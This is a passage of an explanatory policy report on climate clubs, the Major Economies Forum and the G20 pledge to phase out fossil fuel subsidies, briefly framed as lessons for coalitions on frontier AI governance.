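# Climate clubs and small-group climate coalitions, and what their record suggests for coalitions on frontier AI

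## Why small groups form beside the UN climate treaties

Climate clubs and similar coalitions are groups of states that cooperate on climate change alongside the United Nations negotiations, in which nearly every country takes part. They have multiplied since 2007, when the United States under George W. Bush began convening the largest emitters for separate talks. Some are little more than regular meetings of ministers. Others collect signatures for a voluntary goal, such as cutting methane, and a few try to tie climate policy to trade or finance. Most of their founders complain that the UN process moves too slowly because almost any country can hold it up.

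A few states lead in building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and they might set rules for the most dangerous systems before any universal agreement exists. People concerned with frontier AI therefore look to climate policy, which offers almost twenty years of evidence on what happens when a few states act first on a problem that affects everyone.

### How the UN system decides

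The main negotiations take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty with 198 parties. The parties meet once a year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) and take almost every decision by consensus. A guide for presiding officers from the UNFCCC secretariat (2025) explains this as general agreement, without a vote or a formal objection. A delegation that dislikes a text can let it pass and put its reservations on record afterwards. If it objects at the moment of adoption, though, the chair has to persuade it, suspend the meeting or postpone the item to a later session.

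Most UN environmental treaties let the parties vote as a last resort, and the draft rules for the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, included a two-thirds majority vote. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces how the rule failed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by American lobbyists close to the fossil fuel industry, saw that talks on a stronger treaty were coming and insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, also wanted consensus on money, where developing countries would otherwise outvote them. The parties still have not adopted the rules of procedure. At every COP they apply the draft without its voting rule, so they decide by consensus "by default, rather than by design", as Depledge puts it.

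A few matters can go to a vote, including the election of officers and amendments to the treaties. Amendments need a three-quarters majority of the parties. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to write a voting rule into the convention, but they never found enough support.

How much one country's objection counts depends a good deal on the chair, who can sometimes override it. Six countries stopped the Copenhagen conference from adopting its accord in 2009. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the COP overruled Bolivia, declaring that consensus does not mean unanimity. In Doha in 2012, the chair pushed through an amendment while Russia was asking to speak. Russia retaliated in 2013 by blocking the work of one of the convention's two standing subsidiary bodies for a whole session.

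The latest COP, held in Antalya in November 2026, shows the difficulty again. It ended two days late with agreement on 36 agenda items but not on its main political text, after a dispute over fossil fuels, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which in their account threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' climate policy, and other delegations may give a different account. If they are right, governments that find a text too weak can use the consensus rule to block it, as can those that find it too strong. The parties also failed to settle how the UNFCCC takes decisions, and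 they carried that item over to next year.

Depledge argues that the lack of a voting rule has slowed the UN climate regime, because a handful of objections has led governments to abandon or water down countless decisions. That seems likely, although nobody can rerun the negotiations with a voting rule to check. Governments still adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement by consensus. A vote also would not have bound a government that refused to ratify the result, as the United States did with Kyoto.

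### Kyoto's targets and the Paris pledges

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997 and in force from 2005, set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, first for 2008–2012 and then, under a later amendment, for 2013–2020. Developing countries had no such limits, and the United States never ratified the protocol. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, the political scientists Keohane and Victor (2010) judged its practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic". They also thought the protocol was hard to repair from within. Kazakhstan, for instance, had asked for over a decade to join the countries with targets so that it could take part in carbon trading, without success.

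The Paris Agreement of 2015 reversed this. Every party writes its own climate plan, a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. The shared aim is to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each government decides how much to contribute and faces no penalty for contributing little. Nearly every country joined, but their combined pledges fall short of the shared aim. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reported the UN's estimate that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if countries other than the United States kept their pledges, 0.3 degrees more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the UNFCCC itself in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

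### Why countries leave the work to others

Behind both treaties lies a problem of incentives. A stable climate is a global public good: everybody enjoys it whether or not they helped to pay for it, and nobody can shut anyone else out. Suppose a country would bear 2% of the world's climate damage, and that it could spend $1 billion on emission cuts that prevent $5 billion of damage worldwide. The world would come out $4 billion ahead. The country itself would get back $100 million for its $1 billion. Its cheapest course is free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of other countries' efforts without making a comparable effort, and every other government can do the same sum. (The economist William Nordhaus later built a formal model on this.)

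Trade makes the problem worse, because if one country puts a price on carbon and its neighbour does not, steelmaking and its emissions may move to the neighbour. Economists call this carbon leakage. One remedy is a border adjustment, a charge on imports meant to match the carbon price that domestic producers pay. A penalty tariff is blunter. It applies to goods from countries outside the group whatever the goods' carbon content, and is meant to make those countries join.

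Keohane and Victor describe four situations in which states cooperate despite the temptation to free-ride:

- Moving first pays, for example because a clean technology promises large profits.
- The action brings local benefits. Cutting soot slows warming and also cleans the air at home.
- Leading states can exclude those who do not contribute from something valuable. Compliance with the rules against oil pollution from ships rose sharply once ships that broke them could lose access to major ports.
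- The players are so few that they can watch one another and retaliate, as under the treaty that protected the North Pacific fur seal.

Small groups benefit from being able to exclude outsiders and monitor each other. But a climate coalition can't exclude outsiders from the atmosphere, so it has to create something it can close to them, usually access to its carbon market or its import market.

*Climate clubs* (Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl, 2021) points to research that treats the unequal distribution of power and resources, rather than free-riding, as the main obstacle. This matters for club design because if a government holds back to protect coal regions that would lose out, a foreign tariff threat may raise the cost of inaction but does nothing for those regions.

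### Clubs, pledges and the patchwork around them

Many commentators use the word "club" loosely, to mean "just any arrangement that is less than multilateral", as Robert Falkner, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, told E&E News. A better name for this broad idea is a minilateral coalition, meaning a group of states, far fewer than all of them, that cooperates on a global problem. A club in the strict sense is a coalition that gives its members benefits outsiders do not get, or spares them penalties outsiders face. A pledge coalition asks only that states endorse a voluntary goal, with no penalty for missing it or staying out. Such a coalition may be useful, but it barely changes the calculation in the $1 billion example.

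Keohane and Victor call the whole collection a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one issue with no single body in charge. In their 2010 draft, they counted four attempts to form clubs, by the G8, the G20, the Major Economies Forum (the series of meetings that Bush began) and an Asia-Pacific technology partnership. The complex also included the UNFCCC, World Bank funds, the ozone treaty and various bilateral deals.

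They give three reasons for the patchwork. First, climate change is many problems, which call for different institutions. Controlling emissions requires getting reluctant states to act, whereas the worry with reflecting sunlight away from the earth is that one state could act too easily. Second, interests differ, so states that agree on something build an institution around it and see little gain in making the concessions a universal deal would require. Third, governments that moved early have put work into their own arrangements and do not want to rebuild them. Europe, for example, shaped its domestic policy around Kyoto-style targets.

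Keohane and Victor think the patchwork can adapt faster than a single treaty and can include policies that a universal negotiation would never allow. Their main example is border adjustments, since developing countries would veto them in any UN text. They concede that overlapping bodies can also block one another, or let governments choose whichever has the weakest rules. Their case rests on comparing the patchwork with the universal treaties that governments might actually accept, and they think an ideal universal treaty would probably be better. In the published version of the article, Keohane and Victor (2011) still saw little reason to expect emissions cuts fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

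### Falkner's three arguments, and his doubts

In his 2016 article *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, Falkner divided the arguments for small groups into three categories, which were bargaining efficiency, club benefits and international legitimacy. He has doubts about all three, and he and his co-authors developed those doubts in 2021.

The simplest argument for small groups is that bargaining is easier when fewer parties have interests to reconcile and fewer side deals are needed. Falkner and colleagues interviewed diplomats and experts, one of whom thought a small group a great idea if it covered 80% of emissions. But a group with that share of the world's emissions has the same disputes as the full conference. Its members are included because they are powerful, regardless of their ambition, so they tend to settle on what the least willing member will accept. Falkner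 grants that regular talks in a small group can build trust.

A climate club could try to change states' incentives by offering its members preferential trade, technology or finance, and withholding these from states that stay out or break the rules. The objection is that such a club would be hard to start. Its founders would have to agree on binding rules and sanctions, which the major powers have refused to do in the UN. Even if they agreed, high carbon tariffs might provoke retaliation or a case at the World Trade Organization before they attracted any new members.

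The legitimacy argument is that an international order lasts only if the great powers support it, and that they will support one that gives them a special place in return for special responsibilities, somewhat as permanent seats do on the UN Security Council. But even if the great powers consider a small group legitimate, other countries may see it as a way to bypass them. Falkner and colleagues describe deep suspicion in the UN talks about rich and powerful emitters taking control, and Keohane and Victor record that the main bloc of developing countries attacked small-group efforts in 2009.

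Some of this rests on interviews with only 24 people, conducted in 2020. Seventeen of them had not heard of the club idea, and the interviewers then described only its strictest version. Their worries about fairness and protectionism are therefore better evidence about clubs with sanctions than about looser groups.

### Normative, bargaining and transformational clubs

Falkner and colleagues also sort the groups by what they are for. (They use "club" in the broad sense.)

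A normative club gathers states behind a shared commitment. The paper's example is the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to give up coal power, though it is more strictly a pledge coalition. Such groups are easy to found because nobody has to negotiate over who pays. They can set an example and embarrass laggards, but according to the paper they may also reward empty promises, especially when the deadline is thirty years away and a future government would have to meet it.

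A bargaining club brings together powerful states, whether or not they are willing to act on climate change, to work out compromises. The Major Economies Forum is the standard example. It is fairly easy to convene, but according to Falkner and colleagues, it had produced no agreement on actual emission cuts by the time they wrote.

A transformational club adds binding rules, benefits for members and penalties. The leading example is Nordhaus's proposal, never implemented, for a group of countries with a common carbon price and a uniform tariff on everyone else. Several of the interviewees thought the European Union came closest in practice. The 2021 paper describes this type of club as the only one that directly addresses free-riding, and also the least politically feasible. It called the club's promise untested, which was fair at the time. The EU has since begun to charge for the carbon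 in some imports, which provides at least a partial test.

### Output, outcome and impact

It helps to judge these coalitions separately on their output, outcome and impact. Output is what the coalition produces, such as declarations, funds or model regulations. Outcome is how its members' behaviour changes, and impact is how the problem changes as a result. For a coalition against methane leaks, the output might be a signed pledge and a technical handbook, the outcome new rules that make oil companies repair their pipes, and the impact less methane in the air than there would otherwise have been.

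Output is easy to count, and coalitions advertise it. The other two are harder to measure because states choose whether to join. A country that was already closing its last coal plants gives up very little by joining an alliance against coal. Membership can then grow, and members' coal use can fall, without the alliance having caused any of the decline. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the coalition. Researchers have several methods for estimating it, but none is easy to apply to a group of states that chose to join.

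## The Major Economies Forum, 2007 to the present

On 31 May 2007 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would bring the world's largest economies together for talks on energy and climate change. Their officials first met in Washington that September, under the name Major Economies Meeting. In 2005 his administration had already formed a smaller group, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, with Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea, to cooperate on technology without emission targets. The 17 members of the new meeting were these six countries plus the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and South Africa.

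Barack Obama relaunched the group in March 2009 as the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate. Its members met six times between April and October of that year to prepare for the UN conference in Copenhagen.

### A meeting without an organisation

The Forum was founded on the idea that a small group of rich and developing countries with most of the world's emissions would agree more easily than the whole UN and could then help the UN talks progress, according to Dialogue Earth's *How the Major Economies Forum facilitates ambitious climate action* (2022). In *Promising Prospects for President Biden's 2021 Climate Summit* (2021), John Kirton, who directs the University of Toronto's research groups on the G7 and G20, writes that the 17 members accounted for about 80% of both global greenhouse gas emissions and global economic output.

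The 80% figure is imprecise. IISD (2023), a sustainable development institute, still gave it two years later, although the guest list had changed considerably. Russia and South Africa did not attend the leaders' meetings of 2022 and 2023, while Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did.

The United States invited the members and chaired the meetings. The Forum had no founding treaty or secretariat, and it could not bind its members. It gave them no trade or financial advantage over outsiders, so it was never a club in the strict sense. At their first meeting under Obama, the members agreed that the Forum was not an alternative to the UN negotiations.

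### What the leaders agreed in 2008 and 2009

The leaders issued joint declarations at two summits, both held alongside G8 meetings. These declarations were the closest the Forum came to making decisions.

Kirton counts 30 commitments in the first declaration, issued in Japan in July 2008. Many of them are promises to keep cooperating, or to "promote" or "consider" something. The leaders thought it "desirable" for the UN negotiations to adopt a long-term goal for global emissions, but they proposed no figure. The developed members promised absolute cuts in their own emissions, while the developing members promised only to aim for lower emissions than they would otherwise have had. This was a softer version of Kyoto's division between rich and poor countries. Cutting the number of governments from nearly 200 to 17 had not removed the main dispute, which is what Falkner and colleagues would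 expect of a group chosen for its members' size.

The second declaration, issued in L'Aquila, Italy, on 9 July 2009, is the better known. In it the leaders "recognize the scientific view" that warming since pre-industrial times "ought not to exceed 2 degrees C". This is weaker than adopting a target, but the leaders of the United States, China, India and Russia had now all recognised the same limit. The Copenhagen Accord used very similar wording five months later.

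The leaders promised to work before Copenhagen to identify a goal for "substantially reducing global emissions by 2050", but they did not agree on a percentage, a base year or a division of the effort. Neither this promise nor a temperature limit alone was enough to calculate any member's share of the reductions.

Kirton's research group scores how far governments comply with summit promises. It has scored two of the 30 commitments from 2008 and found average compliance of 67%, with the United States at 50%. It has scored none of the nine from L'Aquila. Two commitments out of 39 are too few to judge the Forum by, and even a high score would be weak evidence that governments did more than they would have done without the Forum.

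### Private talks before Paris

The Forum's defenders put more weight on its discussions than on its declarations. Daniel Reifsnyder, a former US State Department official, described frank, very high-level conversations that changed what the main negotiators expected of each other, even when nobody wrote the result down. According to Dialogue Earth, Todd Stern and Xie Zhenhua, the American and Chinese climate envoys, could meet at the Forum before their governments set up a more exclusive channel, and American and Indian officials did the same. The article credits the Forum with helping to shape the agreements between the United States and several emerging economies that prepared the ground for the Paris Agreement. It also credits early discussions there with helping two later deals, on aviation emissions and on HFCs, the powerful warming gases used in refrigeration.

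This is plausible, and it fits Falkner's view that regular talks in a small group can build trust. But the evidence is thin and comes largely from people close to the American side. The United States and China also had strong reasons to talk before Paris, with or without the Forum. We can say with confidence only that the Forum gave negotiators a convenient place to begin.

### The Clean Energy Ministerial

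At L'Aquila, the leaders also set up a Global Partnership on low-carbon technology. They said they would greatly increase public spending on research, development and demonstration, "with a view to doubling" it by 2015. They asked volunteer countries to draw up plans for particular technologies by November 2009.

The volunteers wrote plans for ten technologies. India and Japan covered efficient coal plants, for instance, and Germany and Spain covered solar power. Each plan estimated how much the technology could cut emissions, described the obstacles to it and listed policies governments might adopt. In July 2010, energy ministers met in Washington for the first Clean Energy Ministerial to continue this work.

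The Ministerial has since become a separate institution from the Forum. It has met about once a year, including during Donald Trump's first term, and held its fifteenth meeting in Brazil in 2024. The Clean Energy Ministerial's *CEM15 Outcomes Newsletter* (2024) announced South Korea as the next host. Germany and the International Energy Agency will host the 2027 meeting in Paris, according to the IEA (2026).

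The Clean Energy Ministerial's achievements are harder to identify. In its review of 2024, it counted more than 1,000 delegates, three "emblematic deliverables", four new workstreams and four mentions of its work in a G7 communiqué. It reported similar outputs from its sixteenth meeting, including a declaration on sustainable lifestyles and a first forum for energy regulators. These outputs may have changed energy policy somewhere, but a count of delegates and declarations is not evidence that they did.

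### Biden's launchpad

Joe Biden reconvened the Forum in April 2021 as part of a larger summit of 40 leaders. He wanted to use it to launch projects that some of the major economies would join, whereas Bush and Obama had used it to look for a common position among them.

Biden used the next meeting, on 17 September 2021, to gather early support for the Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the EU were about to launch. The White House (2021) reported that he planned similar "targeted endeavors" in energy, industry, land and the ocean. About ten leaders joined the video call. China, Germany, India and Russia sent ministers or envoys to a separate session with John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy.

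Two more leaders' meetings followed, on 17 June 2022 and 20 April 2023. Neither the summary from the White House (2022) nor the White House's *Chair's Summary of the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate* (2023) contains a joint declaration like L'Aquila's. A chair's summary is the host's own account of a meeting, and no other government has to agree to its wording. Each summary lists joint initiatives and the governments that backed them, some of which were not at the meeting. Five of the twelve give an idea of the range:

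| Year | Initiative | Aim | Backers besides the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Clean Energy Technologies Demonstration Challenge | $90 billion of public money by 2026 for commercial-scale demonstration projects | Canada, European Commission, France, Germany, Indonesia, Italy, UAE, UK |
| 2022 | Zero-emission vehicle goal | Half of new light-duty vehicle sales by 2030 | Canada, Chile, European Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Mexico, Norway, UK |
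| 2022 | Global Fertilizer Challenge | $100 million by that year's COP for more efficient fertiliser use and alternatives | European Commission, Germany, Norway |
| 2023 | Shipping goals | Support for a zero-emission goal for international shipping by 2050 at the International Maritime Organization | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, UK |
| 2023 | Carbon Management Challenge | Announcements by that year's COP to speed up carbon capture and removal | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Egypt, EU, Japan, Norway, Saudi Arabia, UAE |

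Governments announced these initiatives at the Forum's meetings, but the Forum as a body did not decide on them, and governments that did not join took on no obligations. China and India attended both meetings, yet neither appears among the backers of any of the twelve initiatives. Brazil attended in 2023 and repeated its promise to end deforestation by 2030, but it did not back the joint effort on forests.

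This approach let willing governments start at once and kept reluctant ones from watering down the text, as often happens at a COP. However, the point of convening these countries was that together they produce most of the world's emissions. Without the largest and third-largest emitters, the initiatives lost that advantage, and Biden could have launched most of them with the same partners at a G7 summit.

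Some of the money was also less new than the headline figures suggest. The United States and the European Commission "highlighted planned investments" of more than $50 billion towards the $90 billion for demonstration projects. If they had already planned this spending, the Forum may only have given them an occasion to announce it.

### The last meeting and the American withdrawals

The leaders' last meeting appears to have been in April 2023. The Independent's *Biden touts US efforts as oil overshadows climate summit* reported that it came with less White House fanfare than earlier ones.

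On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). In it he told federal agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) names several climate bodies among them, including the UNFCCC and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

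An American president can end the Forum by not inviting anyone, whereas leaving the UNFCCC requires the United States to give notice and wait. The withdrawals made a revival under Trump very unlikely, because the Forum's purpose was to help a UN process that the United States is now leaving. The United States still gathers the major economies when it wants to. In September 2026 it hosted the energy ministers of the G20, which includes all 17 of the Forum's original members, but the subject was "energy abundance" (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances U.S. Energy Priorities at G20 Energy Abundance Ministerial*, 2026).

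### Whether a forum can outlast its convener

The Major Economies Forum's history suggests that a forum convened by one state lasts only as long as that state's interest. During Trump's first term, nobody had scheduled another meeting by September 2017, according to climatechange.ie's *China, EU and Canada to take lead on climate at Montreal meeting*, and the Forum stayed dormant until Biden revived it four years later. Dialogue Earth warned in 2022 that the Forum would endure only if other members began to use it for deals among themselves, and there is little sign that they did.

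The dates complicate the argument a little. The Forum did not depend on one party, since it survived the change from a Republican to a Democratic president in 2009. If its leaders last met in April 2023, it had lapsed 21 months before Biden left office, so having a president who cared about climate change was not enough to keep it going. He also had to think another meeting was worthwhile.

The Forum's products outlived it, which answers the charge that it was fragile. The Clean Energy Ministerial is the best example, and it probably lasted because other governments take turns hosting it. The 2°C limit passed into the UN agreements, where no single government could cancel it, and the methane pledge has many members outside the Forum. These cases suggest that a temporary forum can do lasting work if it hands its projects to others early. But an institution can survive for years without cutting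 emissions, so the survival of these projects doesn't show whether the Forum did much good.

Other governments could also replace the Forum. Canada, China and the EU convened their own Ministerial on Climate Action in Montreal in September 2017. The Government of Canada's *Ministerial meeting on climate action co-chairs summary* (2017) records that 34 governments attended, including small and vulnerable states such as Fiji, the Maldives and the Marshall Islands. According to DW's *EU, Canada, China convene climate summit in Montreal*, the organisers meant to meet without a senior American minister, partly because they feared Washington would disrupt the next UN talks.

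The new meeting has three conveners, so it does not depend on any one government. It continued after Biden revived the Forum and after Trump returned to office. The Government of Canada's *9th Ministerial meeting on climate action* (2025) lists 25 governments at the Toronto session in autumn 2025. Euronews' *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says* (2026) reports that at the tenth session, held in Brussels in June 2026, China's environment minister said climate cooperation must go on without the United States.

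The Ministerial has not obviously achieved more than the Forum. Debergh (2026), in *10th Ministerial on Climate Action*, concedes that the Ministerial's effect is hard to measure, but finds few tangible outputs and no sign that it has eased COP negotiations.

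## The G20 promise to phase out fossil fuel subsidies, 2009 to 2026

The G20 made a more concrete promise than the Major Economies Forum ever did. Its members in 2009 were the Forum's 17 plus Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Their leaders agreed at the Pittsburgh summit that September, eleven weeks after L'Aquila, to "phase out and rationalize over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies". Barack Obama put the subsidies at $300 billion, according to beSpacific's *President Affirms Commitment to International Cooperation*.

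This promise should have been easier to keep than a promise to cut emissions. In the earlier $1 billion example, a country paid the whole cost and other countries got most of the benefit. A government that stops selling petrol below cost keeps the money, and its own cities get cleaner air, so free-riding explains little of what went wrong. Black, Celniak and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Underpriced and Overused*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, that ending sales below cost everywhere would bring net benefits worth 0.5% of global GDP and leave carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 about 6% lower than otherwise.

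### What the wording left open

Some G20 members, including the United States, had tried for five years to get subsidies onto the agenda, but others, especially Saudi Arabia, had blocked them. *The G20 and Fossil Fuel Subsidies* (Skovgaard 2021) explains that this changed in 2009 because the financial crisis had turned the G20 from a meeting of finance ministers into a meeting of leaders, who had more power to decide, and because the United States held the presidency and wrote the draft.

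The draft gave governments five years. China insisted on "medium term" instead, which nobody defined. Brazil, Russia, India and China also had the word "rationalize" added, so a government could claim to keep the promise by reorganising a subsidy without ending it.

The word "inefficient" gave governments even more discretion. The leaders exempted support for clean energy and wanted governments to keep helping poor people pay for energy, for instance with cash transfers. Ministers would draw up plans "based on their national circumstances", according to the text that eNewsUSA (2009) reprinted. Officials later failed to define an inefficient subsidy. They could not even agree whether help for oil and gas producers counted, so they let each government decide for itself, which meant a government could comply by declaring its subsidies efficient.

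Skovgaard argues that several members would have rejected anything more specific. Only the G7 and the North American leaders' summit have agreed on a deadline, and neither includes China, India or Saudi Arabia. By 2016 China had changed its position and was pressing for a deadline alongside the United States, but the G20 still failed to set one at a meeting in Beijing (BusinessGreen, *G20 nations fail to agree timeline for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies*).

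### Two ways of counting a subsidy

Because there is no agreed definition of a fossil fuel subsidy, estimates of the total depend on who makes them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) and the IMF use the price-gap method, which compares what buyers pay for a fuel with what it costs to supply. For a country that exports the fuel, the supply cost includes the money it gives up by not selling abroad. An oil exporter can therefore sell petrol at home for more than it costs to produce and still have a large subsidy by this measure.

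The IMF divides fossil fuel subsidies into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit subsidy is the gap between a fuel's price and its supply cost. An implicit subsidy is the cost of environmental and social damage that the price leaves out, such as warming, air pollution, traffic jams and accidents.

Suppose a country uses 10 billion litres of petrol a year and sells it at 50 cents a litre. Black and colleagues put the usual supply cost at 80 to 90 cents, so take 85. The explicit subsidy is 35 cents a litre, or $3.5 billion a year. They put the climate damage at about 20 cents and local pollution in most countries at 10 cents or less. If congestion and accidents add another 30 cents, the damage comes to 60 cents a litre and the implicit subsidy to $6 billion. (This leaves out sales tax, which the IMF would add.)

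Now suppose the world oil price rises until supplying a litre costs $1.20. If the government holds the pump price at 50 cents and people use as much petrol as before, the explicit subsidy doubles to $7 billion without any change in policy.

The other method is an inventory, a list of individual government measures with a cost for each. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the best-known one. It covers direct payments and tax breaks, including many that the price-gap method would miss. For example, if a country taxes petrol at 60 cents a litre and diesel at 45, an inventory can include the 15-cent difference as a subsidy to diesel, even though both fuels may sell for far more than they cost to supply.

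The diesel subsidy would therefore disappear from the list if the government cut its petrol tax to 45 cents, even though drivers would pay no more for diesel. OECD (2025) also warns against comparing countries' tax breaks, because each country measures them against its own normal tax rate. Governments that publish detailed budgets may look worse because more of their subsidies can be found. Price-gap figures have the opposite weakness of missing some subsidies, and Koplow, in *Defining and Measuring Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, treats them as a lower bound.

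The size of fossil fuel subsidies depends heavily on what is counted. Black and colleagues estimate explicit subsidies at $725 billion worldwide in 2024 and implicit subsidies at $6.7 trillion. The $7 trillion figure in headlines is therefore mostly damage that nobody pays for, and only a small part is money from government budgets.

### Self-reports and peer reviews

From 2010 the members reported each year on their own inefficient subsidies and their progress in removing them, and nobody had the authority to correct their reports. According to Skovgaard, seven members reported that they had no inefficient subsidies: Australia, Brazil, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

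In 2012 the leaders asked their finance ministers to look into voluntary peer reviews, which later replaced the self-reports as the main check. The reviews paired a rich country with an emerging economy so that neither group could complain of double standards. Each country first wrote a report on its own subsidies, which a panel of other governments and international organisations, chaired by the OECD, then examined.

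China and the United States were the first countries to undergo G20 peer reviews of their fossil fuel subsidies. They announced the reviews in December 2013 and published them in September 2016, according to Green Fiscal Policy Network's *G20 peer review of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies*. Each country sat on the other's review panel. Together they identified more than $20 billion a year in inefficient subsidies, according to CleanTechnica's *US & China Fossil Fuel Subsidies Exceed $20 Billion Annually* (2016).

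Germany and Mexico followed with peer reviews in 2017. Germany's found 22 measures worth $17.6 billion in 2016, and Mexico's found ten worth $2.6 billion, according to Green Fiscal Policy Network's *G20 peer review of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies in Germany and Mexico*. Critics said Germany's list was incomplete.

Indonesia and Italy completed the third pair of reviews in 2019. By then the six reviews had covered more than 100 policies, and two-thirds of the subsidies went to people and firms that use fuel rather than to producers (OECD 2019). Argentina and Canada planned to go next, but IISD's *Solo Acts* (2025) lists only the original six.

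These reviews probably did some good, because officials learned from one another and governments had to accept in public that particular tax breaks were subsidies. But all six countries that took part had already told the G20 that they had inefficient subsidies. None of the seven that denied having any took part, so the process was most thorough where governments were already fairly open. A proposal to bring back compulsory self-reports, this time checked by international organisations, had not won agreement by 2020.

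### Fifteen years of figures

The OECD and the IEA combine their inventory and price-gap figures into a global total. Carbon Brief's *OECD fossil fuel subsidies added up to at least $373bn in 2015* reported the first of these totals, for 2010 to 2015. The table continues the series with figures from the OECD's 2019 brochure, *Lessons learnt and good practice from APEC economy fossil-fuel subsidy peer reviews* (2022), *Cost of support measures for fossil fuels decreased sharply in 2023* (2024) and 2025 inventory.

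| Year | Combined OECD and IEA total |
|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | Between $373 billion and $617 billion a year |
| 2017 | $340 billion |
| 2020 | $351 billion |
| 2022 | $1.6 trillion |
| 2023 | $1.1 trillion ($1.03 trillion without the United States) |
| 2024 | $916 billion, without the United States |

The number of countries changes a little from one report to the next. The United States, which drafted the Pittsburgh promise, asked the OECD to remove its data from the latest edition, so one of the main public records of who is keeping the promise no longer covers it. The dollar figures are also not adjusted for economic growth. On the IMF's measure, explicit subsidies fell to 0.5% of world GDP in 2020, rose to 1.3% in 2022 and were back to 0.6% in 2024 (IMF's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies*). None of these series shows the steady decline that the leaders promised.

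Fossil fuel subsidies rise and fall mostly with the price of oil and gas. The IEA's *The global energy crisis pushed fossil fuel consumption subsidies* (2023) put subsidies to consumers at over $1 trillion in 2022, double the 2021 level, which was almost five times the 2020 level. The 2022 increase came mainly because world prices rose far above what many consumers were paying after Russia invaded Ukraine. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, part of the G20's network of think tanks, also concludes that world prices, not policy, have driven changes in spending, apart from a few major reforms.

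This is hard to express as a single percentage, because governments also respond to high prices with new support, but the 2024 figures give a rough idea. More than three-fifths of that year's total came from selling fuel below market prices, and this part rises and falls directly with the world price. It shrank by $35 billion from 2023 to 2024, while direct payments and tax breaks shrank by $71 billion, largely because emergency schemes from the energy crisis were ending. So even the part of the decline that reflected policy was mostly governments withdrawing support they had introduced in response to high prices.

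The same thing is happening in 2026. War between the United States and Iran has disrupted oil supplies through the Strait of Hormuz, and oil averaged $95.60 a barrel in March (IISD, *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Explained*, 2026). By 7 April, about 43 countries had introduced price caps, fuel tax cuts or other support (IISD, *The USD 1.2 Trillion Problem*, 2026). Official subsidy totals for the year are not yet available, but they are unlikely to show a fall.

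### Why India and Indonesia reformed

Some governments did make large changes. India let the market set petrol prices in 2010 and diesel prices in October 2014. Indonesia ended its main petrol subsidy in January 2015 and made the diesel subsidy a fixed amount per litre.

The timing suggests domestic causes. Oil prices roughly halved in the second half of 2014, so both governments could remove subsidies without making drivers pay much more. Both had also just taken office. India had objected to treating subsidies as a climate issue, so a climate promise is unlikely to have prompted its decision.

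Broader evidence supports this. Mahdavi, Martinez-Alvarez and Ross, in *Why Do Governments Tax or Subsidize Fossil Fuels?*, tracked petrol taxes and subsidies in 157 countries from 2003 to 2015 and found little net change worldwide. Policy seemed to depend on a country's income and fossil fuel wealth, not its environmental commitments. Governments that did reform did so for domestic political reasons that followed no clear pattern. The study covers only petrol, and it ends six years after the Pittsburgh summit, so it could have missed a slower effect.

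Reforms also tend not to last. Energyworth Online's *Fuel subsidy reforms misfire in most oil-producing countries* describes a study in which 91% of petrol subsidy reforms failed within three years. Governments cancelled a third of them, often after mass protests, while inflation, weaker currencies or higher oil prices eroded others. Indonesia, for example, was selling both petrol and diesel below supply cost again in 2024, according to Black and colleagues. India's reform has held up better. India no longer appears among the countries that sell road fuel below cost, though it still subsidises natural gas.

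The best argument for the pledge is that it helped people in government who already wanted reform. A finance minister who wants to end a costly subsidy can tell colleagues that the country has promised to do so. This may well have happened, but it is hard to see from outside government. The link is clearer in Canada, where IISD gives the G7 and G20 commitments partial credit for a national framework to phase out inefficient subsidies. Canada has reformed nine federal subsidies, and Italy abolished five in 2021, two years after its peer review, but total subsidies did not fall much in response.

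### The G7 misses its deadline

In 2016 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, promised to end inefficient fossil fuel subsidies by 2025. The G20 had been unable to set a date.

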